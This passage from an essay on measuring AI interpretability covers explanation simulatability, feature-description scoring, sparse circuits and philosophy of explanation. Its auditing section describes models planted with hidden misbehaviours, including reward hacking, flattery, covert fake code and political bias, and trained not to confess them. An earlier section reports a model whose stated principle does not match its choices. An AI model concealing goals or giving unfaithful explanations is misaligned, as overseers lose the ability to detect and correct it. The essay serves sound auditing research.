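| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest NSG. The predictors were most accurate on Gemini 3 Flash when they had explanations, but they were also most accurate on it without them. Bigger models scored higher within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

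NSG varied widely between datasets. It was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing, which would kill four men, or swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. After reading a leading model's explanation, all five predictors were wrong about the model on 6% to 9% of questions, depending on the model. Some predictors may also have been wrong without the explanation.

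NSG also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, the weakest of the five predictors was right 65% of the time and the strongest 79%. Explanations raised their accuracy by about 12 and 5 points respectively. All five tended to expect the model to change its answer when it didn't. Explanations cut this error by a third to a half, which accounts for part of the gain. A language model used as a predictor can also make its predictions without using the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines.

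An explanation might help with predictions simply because it sensibly justifies the answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. They take the drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outside model lacks. That may be right, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the one it was explaining.

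NSG measures behavioural faithfulness, which is agreement between the outputs predicted from an explanation and the model's actual outputs. It does not measure explanatory faithfulness, which is agreement between the steps an explanation describes and the steps the model takes internally. Two explanations that lead to the same predictions get the same score even if they describe different processes. The score also depends on how an explanation is written. In the Qwen models, the short explanations written for users had a higher NSG than the long chains of thought the models wrote while working out their answers, possibly because the predictors found it harder to pick out the relevant parts of a text five times as long.

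The positive result may not hold for other kinds of question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tried a similar test on two Qwen models, and the models' explanations did not help any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Feature descriptions

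Researchers can also ask for predictions about a part of the model. A written description of a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature should let another person predict which texts activate it.

Automated scoring of this kind goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a project by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-4 passages of text together with a neuron's activation on each token, and had it write a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then took the description and a passage without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted activations *p* and the true activations *a*, taken over all the tokens *t*:

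*r* = Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)(*p*ₜ − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)² · Σ(*p*ₜ − *p̄*)²]

Here *ā* and *p̄* are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The team scored a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly.

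This procedure became too expensive when researchers started to train sparse autoencoders with millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argued that it also put too much emphasis on how strongly a feature activates. A typical feature is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting whether it is active at all is most of the task. They replaced the prediction of exact activations with yes-or-no questions.

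The system first records each feature's activations over 10 million tokens. It then gives a language model 40 short passages in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and the model writes a description of the feature. For one feature, the passages included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the description was roughly "words for movement or change, often a return". A language model then uses the description in two tests. In detection, it predicts whether the feature is active in an unmarked passage. The description above should lead it to predict activity in "we needed to go back to" but not in "frozen pizzas, snacks". In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones on which the feature is active.

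Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, scores both tests by balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of true cases accepted + share of false cases rejected)

A scorer that accepts every passage gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scorer accepts 80 of 100 passages where the feature is active and rejects 90 of 100 where it is not. Its balanced accuracy is the mean of 0.8 and 0.9, or 0.85.

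The two tests catch different mistakes. A description that names the right words but ignores their context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. For example, if a feature is active on "bank" only in passages about rivers, the description "the word bank" would usually be right about which token to mark but wrong about many passages. Fuzzing agreed best with human judgements of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for the original method and 0.59 for detection. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter model would cost $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper version of the original method.

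The choice of passages also affects the result. If the language model writes its description from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, the description tends to be precise but too narrow, and it fails on passages where the activation is weaker. Testing only on the strongest activations would not reveal this problem, so Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions on passages from the whole range of activation strengths.

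A high score on either test means that this language model can use the description to distinguish passages where the feature is active from those where it isn't. But some high scores come from shortcuts, since Chen found simple rules that beat the usual scorers without using the description. Features taken from a network with random weights can also score well.

Even a warranted high score doesn't measure what the feature does to the rest of the network. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 with the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The description "active on full stops" is equally accurate whether the neuron prepares the model to start the next word with a capital letter or helps it count sentences.

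Paulo and colleagues found a feature with the opposite problem. Turning it up makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but it has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such features they proposed an intervention score. They generate text with the feature turned up and without it, and measure how much more likely a language model considers the description after reading the altered text:

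*S* = average of log *P*(description | altered text) − average of log *P*(description | ordinary text)

Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so a researcher who used only fuzzing would set aside some features whose effects on the output are easy to describe.

### Circuit size

Circuit size is a functionally-grounded measure in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, and it involves no reader or description. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* to compare ordinary ("dense") networks with sparse ones, in which nearly every weight is zero.

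They trained the sparse networks on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which should make it easier to trace what it does.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit here consists of nodes, such as individual neurons, joined by edges, which are the nonzero weights between them.

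To find the circuit, a program attaches an adjustable number to every node. If the number is positive, the node stays in the circuit. Otherwise the program ablates the node by fixing it at its average, so that the node no longer carries any information about the current input. The program adjusts the numbers to minimise

loss on the task + *k* × number of nodes kept

where *k* sets how heavily each extra node counts against the circuit. The researchers used a target loss of 0.15. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct continuation, so a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%. Once a circuit meets the target, they count its edges. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 20 counts:

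(*E*₁ × *E*₂ × … × *E*₂₀)^(1/20)

A lower score is better. The geometric mean keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result. For example, if three tasks needed 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean would be 100, while the ordinary average would be 370.

Circuits in the sparse networks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense networks that were about as good at predicting code. The sparse networks also seemed to rely on these circuits, because removing only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task. But the sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense networks of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

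The search may not find the smallest possible circuit. It counts nodes, although the final score counts edges, and Gao and colleagues often found unnecessary nodes that it had left in. More importantly, someone can look at a very small circuit and still not know how it works. The researchers therefore write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability". They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, working out what the nodes represented and changing activations to test their descriptions.

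The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The sign of that value leads the network to close with the same type of mark. The edge count alone does not reveal this mechanism. Even the full description covers only part of what these components do. Of their 41 edges to the rest of the network, 32 play no part in closing quotations, and some of the circuit's nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

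Another circuit selects one or two closing brackets for a list, depending on whether the list is inside another. One component detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head determines whether the average is high enough for two closing brackets.

The average is a poor substitute for a count because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15, again an invented figure. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the network correctly closes both lists. If a longer inner list brings the text to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and we would expect the network to close only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete network. They also correctly predicted that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment would raise the average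 and make the network put two closing brackets after a simple list. Dense networks of similar ability also failed on long lists.

These predictions support the explanation much better than the edge count does. If the researchers had been wrong about the averaging, there would have been no reason to expect failures on long lists in particular. Nanda's team would also count making such predictions as a proxy task, and a more demanding one than finding a small circuit.

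Even so, the researchers had to simplify the bracket circuit by hand, removing components that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. This left 7 nodes and 4 edges. They warn that such simplification can hide complexity if done carelessly. They also recognise that fixing a node at its average is a fairly lenient test. Their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces the activation of a supposedly irrelevant node with its value on another input.

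### Single weights

A circuit explains what some weights contribute to one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim tried to describe single weights without choosing a task first. For each weight, they wanted a short rule that picks out every place in ordinary text where the weight makes a difference.

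They set the weight to zero and compare the network's predictions with the original ones at every token. They collect the places that account for 90% of the total change and give them to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule might be "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule *f*, they remove the weight everywhere except where *f* applies. If *L*₀ is the original network's loss, *L*₁ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and *L*(*f*) is the loss with the weight kept only where *f* applies, then

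recovery = 1 − (*L*(*f*) − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

A recovery of 1 means the weight makes no overall difference outside the tokens the rule applies to. But a rule that applies to every token would also have a recovery of 1, so the researchers repeat the calculation with the weight kept only where the rule does not apply. They call the result the inverse, and the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

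Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. Keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Keeping it only in the other places gives a loss of 2.008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, and the weight passes.

A rule may fit the text that inspired it and fail on other text, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the best rules on ten fresh samples. This made a great difference to the dense networks:

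| Network | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights and depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching models changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four networks stayed in the same order. The comparison between sparse and dense networks is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

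Like a feature description, a rule of this kind describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. The method can also fail for reasons unrelated to the network. The rules mostly concern a word and its immediate neighbours, so if a weight matters whenever the text is about a person, for example, the method will miss it, even though a human could describe that weight in a few words.

### Finding a planted goal

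None of these measures compares an explanation with a known right answer. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a hidden goal in a model, and Nanda's team accepts this approach as a proxy task.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal its goal, which involved reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the system that scores its work). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

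Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The behaviours included flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and secretly writing code that only appears to solve a problem. The researchers planted each behaviour by training a model either on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, and one of the two methods for this worked better than the other.

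The agent can always chat with the model. In each version of the experiment, it also gets one extra tool, such as a sparse autoencoder. After a fixed amount of work, it writes down ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a separate language model judges whether any of them is right. The agent investigates each model 16 times, which makes 896 investigations for each tool. The value of a tool is

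success rate with the tool − success rate with chat alone

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which requires no access to the model's activations, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. The tools that used activations were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training.

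Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but did help in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked about them, and succeeded in 8. Two of the tools that did not use activations led to 15 successes on the same model.

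A tool can give correct information and still have a low success rate. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder showed features connected with the format of such problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Tools could also distract the agent. When researchers altered a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often claimed to have faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. The score therefore depends on both the tool and the investigator, and the tools might rank differently with a better investigator.

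The scoring rule counts one correct guess out of ten as a complete success and does not penalize the nine wrong ones. A company deciding whether to release a model would care a great deal about false accusations. The original model also had some odd behaviors before anyone planted any, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. An agent that reported one of these would have found a real fault but would get no credit for it.

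## Interpretability as having the correct causal explanation

An investigator who discovers a goal that someone planted in a model has learned what the model does, but she may not know which parts of it produce that behaviour, or how. Some researchers and philosophers would say that she has not yet interpreted the model, because that requires a true account of why it behaves as it does. On this view, interpretability means having such an account, and success on a task can be evidence that someone has one. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs a theory of explanation, which philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s.

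### From laws to mechanisms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, modern discussion begins with the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. In this model, we explain an event by deducing it from true premises that include at least one law of nature. For example, we can explain why a metal rod grew longer by deducing it from the law that metals expand when heated and the facts that the rod is metal and was heated. Anyone who knew these premises beforehand could have predicted the result, so Hempel treated explanations as potential predictions in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*.

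An example usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger shows what is wrong with this. A flagpole of height *h* stands on level ground, and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. The length of the pole's shadow is

*s* = *h* / tan θ

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 12-metre pole casts a 12-metre shadow. The height of the pole and the laws of optics explain the length of the shadow. We can also deduce the pole's height *h* from the shadow's length *s* and the sun's elevation θ, using *h* = *s* tan θ. This deduction is just as sound and predicts just as well, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height, which was decided by whoever made the pole.

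A barometer's reading helps people predict storms, but a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. A linear probe may be like a barometer, since it can detect a property in a model's activations even if the model never uses that information.

Wesley Salmon held that we explain an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it, rather than by deducing it. A causal process can carry a mark, as a moving ball carries a scuff. A spot of light sweeping along a wall isn't a causal process, because if it crosses a patch of red film, it turns red there and then white again. Light travels past the pole to the ground, but nothing travels from the shadow to make the pole 12 metres tall, so the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. Salmon's account runs into difficulty because a process can also carry things that are irrelevant to the explanation. A billiard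 cue leaves chalk on the ball, and the ball carries it to the pocket, but the chalk doesn't explain why the ball goes in.

James Woodward's theory, one of the causal theories developed since about 1990 that are the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), deals with relevance directly. It requires an explanation to show how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the factors it cites. An intervention changes one factor and affects the outcome only through that factor. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow doesn't change the pole, so the shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height. The chalk fails this test too, because the ball would have gone in without it. Ablation is roughly an intervention in Woodward's sense.

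In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, not just by listing its causes. A mechanism consists of parts ("entities") and what the parts do ("activities"), organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. As Rabiza recounts in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), the description can stop at whatever components researchers in the field regard as unproblematic. For example, a biologist can explain how the heart pumps blood by describing its chambers, valves and muscles, without describing the particles they are made of.

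Räz (2024) points out in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that none of these theories has won general acceptance. Some explanations are also not causal at all. For example, a network with no hidden layers cannot learn to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, because it is mathematically impossible for any setting of its weights to do so. The correct causal explanation is therefore only one kind of correct explanation, although it is the natural kind to want when asking how a trained model produced an output.

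### A table that predicts everything

A table listing every possible input to a language model with the model's output would let anyone predict the model perfectly, so the table's Normalized Simulatability Gain would be 1. But the table would contain no information about how the model computes each output from the input.

Nobody could build such a table for a real language model. Even the 2,048-token vocabulary of OpenAI's sparse code networks allows 2,048²⁵⁶, or about 10⁸⁴⁸, different texts of 256 tokens. The main problem, though, is that a table doesn't show how a network produces its outputs, even when the task is narrow enough for the table to be tiny. If a network only has to choose the mark that closes a quotation, two rows are enough: a single mark if a single mark opened it, and a double mark if a double mark did. These rows predict the network almost perfectly, but a network could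 produce the same outputs in many different ways.

The table and the shadow fail for different reasons. The shadow doesn't affect the height of the pole, so explaining the height by the shadow reverses cause and effect. An input does cause an output, and changing the opening mark would change the closing one, so the two rows explain something by Woodward's standard. We can learn from them what would happen if the input were different, but not what would happen if someone removed a neuron or trained the network further. Someone who asks why the *network* behaves as it does usually wants to know that as well.

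In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare a model without an explanation to an oracle. Suppose an AI system advises someone to buy a stock. She might trust the advice because the system has been right before, or because she knows its reasons and they concern the company's business. A good record is much less reassuring if the system may be trying to mislead her. They also argue that no description of a large model's behaviour can cover every input separately. Any description has to leave some inputs out or group many together, so it may be wrong about the unfamiliar inputs that people worry about.

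### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that trained networks already contain explanations, which researchers can extract. They reason that a network must have picked up regularities in its training data if it does well on unfamiliar data, and that regularities make short descriptions possible. For instance, an equation and a starting point can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. They argue that a network develops internal structure reflecting such regularities as it learns to generalise. They call the ideal description of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure its "ur-explanation", which consists of computations over representations.

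They adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a neuron to represent whether a quotation opened with a single or a double mark, its activation must carry information about the mark. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at closing quotations. The neuron must also be able to misrepresent the mark. If someone sets it to the value it would have after a single mark when the text contains a double one, the network should tend to treat the text as single-quoted. A probe can establish the first condition, but establishing the other two requires interventions. The conditions therefore exclude neurons that correlate with the mark without affecting the output, as a barometer's reading correlates with a storm without causing it.

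Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is an ur-explanation to find by borrowing the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least approximately true. They argue that the success of neural networks would also be a miracle if the networks' representations did not correspond to anything real. Likewise, they argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the relevant information in the activations at every layer, and the representations it cites pass the tests above, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

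This gives us some reason for confidence, but less than they suggest. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well for centuries, even though it wrongly put the earth at the centre. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a network may have memorised answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, in which case its ur-explanation could be long and uninteresting. They also hold that the ur-explanation is unique, but other researchers have found that several different explanations can fit the same network.

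With an ur-explanation as the target, they can define explanatory faithfulness. Let *x*ᵢ be the model's activations at layer *i*, and let *s*ᵢ be the activations that an explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that

*s*ᵢ closely matches *x*ᵢ at each layer *i*

Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model give the same final outputs. Suppose a model receives the number 3, adds 1 to get 4, and squares that to get 16. According to a proposed explanation, the model squares 3 to get 9, doubles 3 to get 6, and adds 9, 6 and 1. This also gives 16, and the two procedures agree on every number because (*x* + 1)² = *x*² + 2*x* + 1. The explanation has perfect behavioural faithfulness, but it is wrong about the steps, since the model never computes 9 or 6.

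### Four conditions on mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go on to define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions.

The explanation must be *model-level*, meaning that it concerns the network and not the software around it. A chatbot, for example, combines a language model with a procedure for choosing tokens, and may also search the web or call other models. Someone who explains a chatbot's answer by reading its chain of thought is explaining this larger system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the restriction as a historical accident of the field, and they concede that studying one network may reveal little about a system in which many interact.

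The explanation must be *ontic*, meaning that the things it mentions must be real. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk, the explanation has the right causal form, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist.

The explanation must be *causal-mechanistic*, going step by step from cause to effect without gaps. Saying that a cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms mentions real things but gives no steps. Hempel and Oppenheim's sort of explanation also fails this requirement, because it can appeal to the law that metals expand when heated without describing how they expand. A causal-mechanistic explanation would be that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them.

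Finally, it must be *falsifiable*, so that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

These conditions exclude much research that does well on tasks, including methods that only find correlations between activations and human concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still see some value in this research, but they want a clear name for work that meets the conditions so that people can argue about what such work can achieve.

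### Explanations that skip layers

The layer-by-layer definition is hard to apply to the explanations researchers give. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* explains how a network closes quotations by describing one step in layer 0 and another in layer 10. The diagram omits the layers in between as irrelevant, so it is unclear what activations the explanation gives for layers 1 to 9.

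If we read the definition literally, the explanation fails at most layers. Only a complete record of the calculation would match at every layer. In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation". It is a formal proof that a given input produces a given output, and one exists for every network and every input. They say it is typically not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A perfect match is therefore not enough for a good explanation, and a definition that required one would rule out every short explanation.

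It seems more sensible to compare only what the explanation mentions. In a network of this type, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers can read. The account of the quotation circuit implies that two entries written in layer 0 still carry the same information in layer 10, and a researcher can check this. If *r*ᵢ picks out the part of the activations that the explanation is about, the requirement becomes

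*s*ᵢ closely matches *r*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) at each layer where the explanation has a step

Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to this version elsewhere in the paper, where they require an explanation to match the model's causal structure at each *stage* of the causal chain.

But this version is too lenient unless something limits how layers can be grouped. If the whole network is treated as a single stage, only the output can be compared, and the lookup table passes. An explanation that groups layers can be faithful only about the boundaries of its groups, so a claim of faithfulness should specify those boundaries. For the quotation circuit, one could claim to know what the network computes in layers 0 and 10, and that nothing in the layers between them disturbs the signal, without claiming to know what else those layers do.

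The definition has another gap, since it requires activations to match but does not mention interventions. An explanation could correctly give the activations of a neuron that has no effect on the output. The causal-mechanistic condition rules this out, but a high faithfulness score alone would not. Causal abstraction, a framework Williams and colleagues recommend, handles both problems better. It lets a high-level description stand for many low-level details, and researchers test the description by changing the corresponding activations and checking whether the effect is the one the description implies.

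*Weight-sparse transformers* deals with excessive detail by counting edges. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) takes a more general approach and looks for explanations with a short total description, using measures of faithfulness and complexity as practical proxies for that length. It acknowledges that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power, so they model human readers poorly.

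### Whether people could understand the explanation

A correct explanation might involve concepts that no human could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, and they think mechanistic interpretability depends on there being few important ones. They conjecture that there are few, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a system like a neural network, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The conjecture applies to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define.

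The claim is that people could acquire the concepts, even if they don't have them yet, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the explanation should be fairly short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters. They don't argue that the conjecture is true, but they think strong evidence against even the weak form should make researchers in the field consider working on something else.

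There is little evidence so far. Grandmasters did learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which supports the idea that people can acquire a machine's concepts. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, see little reason to expect structure that people could never understand, because scientists routinely invent the concepts they lack. Gao and colleagues, who found the quotation circuit, however, consider it possible that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

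*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that even among the weights with the largest effects on the sparse networks' predictions, only about a quarter had a short rule that held up reliably on fresh text. This doesn't necessarily support the pessimists. A language model wrote the rules and may have missed better ones, and a network may be understandable in larger units even if most of its single weights are not.

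### The quotation circuit under four theories

Each of the four theories implies a different verdict on the quotation circuit. In this circuit, an attention head in layer 10 reads two signals from layer 0, one for the position of the opening quotation mark and one for its type.

A follower of Hempel and Oppenheim would accept that one can deduce which closing mark the circuit favours from the weights and the opening mark. To apply this to the full network, she would need the further premise that the other components make little difference. She would also require a law, and facts about the weights of one network are not laws of nature. If networks trained on code generally turned out to close quotations in this way, that regularity would come closer to being a law. Her theory gives her no good reason to prefer the circuit to the two-row table, because she can deduce the closing mark from the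 table just as well.

A follower of Salmon would like that the account describes a continuous process. The signal enters the residual stream in layer 0 and stays there until the attention head reads it, and if someone altered it on the way, the alteration should persist like the scuff on the ball. He would want someone to check the omitted layers, and might also object that the account isn't about physical processes, since a neuron is a number that a computer can store anywhere. Rabiza replies that neurons are mathematical abstractions of parts of the hardware, but accepts that the matter deserves more discussion.

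Woodward's theory fits the evidence best, because the researchers tested the circuit by ablation. They also tested one claim in the explanation of the circuit, that the attention head's query (the signal that determines what it looks for) is the same whatever the text. When they replaced the query with a constant across all the training data, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for an ablation to zero. So the query isn't strictly constant, but the error is small and they have measured it. Anyone who insists on a *true* explanation has to allow for simplifications like this. Räz sees the lack of strict truth as a threat to the objectivity of explanations, and doubts that anyone can avoid it completely.

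In another experiment, the researchers trained a small sparse network alongside a dense one so that they could translate changes in the sparse network's activations into changes in the dense network's. The sparse network had a quotation circuit much like the original. The researchers gave the dense network double-quoted text and altered its activations as if the signal for the type of mark had indicated a single quotation mark. The dense network then became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark.

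A follower of Woodward would still ask how widely these results hold. Across the training data, one signal in the original circuit was positive inside double quotations, negative inside single ones and near zero elsewhere, as described. But the researchers chose it as an unusually clean example. They also report that their circuits often fail one part of causal scrubbing, which requires any two values the explanation treats as equivalent to be interchangeable. If a positive value means only "double", swapping a large positive value for a small one should make no difference. For some tasks it does, so the explanation must also include what the size of the value means.

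The account has most of what Machamer, Darden and Craver require of a mechanism. It identifies parts (neurons and an attention head), activities (detecting, attending and copying) and the order in which they occur. Their followers might ask whether these are the right parts, since some also do other jobs. They would also want the phenomenon stated more carefully. In the task, the network chooses between two closing marks at a point where one is due. The circuit explains why the network outputs a single mark rather than a double one, but not how it determines that the quotation should end there.

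### Whether researchers are finding mechanisms

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour down into simpler functions (decomposition), finding the parts that carry out each function (localisation) and, where possible, rebuilding the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

The main example is the work of Chris Olah's team on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team found a circuit of about 50,000 parameters, spread over five layers, that detects curves. To find out what individual neurons responded to, they generated images that activated each one as strongly as possible. They then traced the connections backwards and found that early layers detect short lines, which later layers combine into curves. The neurons might instead have been detecting particular curved objects, so the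 team tested them on artificial curves and found that they still responded when the fill and colour changed. Finally, one of the researchers built a curve detector with the same structure by setting the weights by hand, and its responses were very similar to those of the original. This is good evidence for the team's explanation, because a detector built from it probably wouldn't have worked if the explanation had left out something essential.

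Kästner and Crook expect that knowing a model's mechanisms will help people anticipate failures that ordinary tests miss. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Marking the label as the important part of the image does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers explained the mistake by finding neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

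Rabiza applies Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms to networks in more detail. The entities include neurons, filters and circuits, and the activities include the operations that turn one layer's activations into the next. He also counts backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust the weights during training, as an activity. This seems to mix an explanation of how the network came to have its parts with an explanation of how those parts classify an image, which happens after training is over.

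Joachim Stein's *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?* (July 2026) argues that it does not. Several philosophers hold that mechanistic explanation fails for sufficiently complex systems, because such systems resist decomposition into parts with separate functions. Neural networks seem to be such systems, so either they are simpler than they appear or the research isn't producing mechanistic explanations. Stein thinks the evidence counts against the first possibility and that case studies of central examples in the field support the second.

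Some of OpenAI's results suggest that Stein has a point. The circuit that tracks nested brackets uses six channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 59 other components, with another 1,217 connections, to reach their simple description. This network was sparse, whereas nearly all the models people use are dense and harder to break down into small circuits.

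But decomposition can work better in some places than in others. Even the simplified bracket circuit led to correct predictions about when the full network would fail, and the hand-built curve detector worked. These cases don't show that researchers could decompose a whole network in the same way. But even if Stein is right, the research may still explain something. A researcher who knows that changing a certain activation changes the output in a predictable way has a causal explanation by Woodward's standard, even if she can't divide the network into parts with separate jobs. Stein's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that the explanations are mechanistic than that they are causal.

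Williams and colleagues agree with Kästner and Crook that the field is looking for mechanisms, but they reject the assumption that each network has one true decomposition. For example, larger sparse autoencoders often split a feature into several narrower ones, and researchers have no principled way to decide which set is right. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct set, whereas many researchers see this as a sign that they haven't yet found the real features. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the true level, because mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms.

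They also think researchers have underrated behavioural evidence. A mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some behaviour, so researchers first have to describe that behaviour carefully. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways, so a model's mistakes on unusual inputs can help identify which algorithm it uses.

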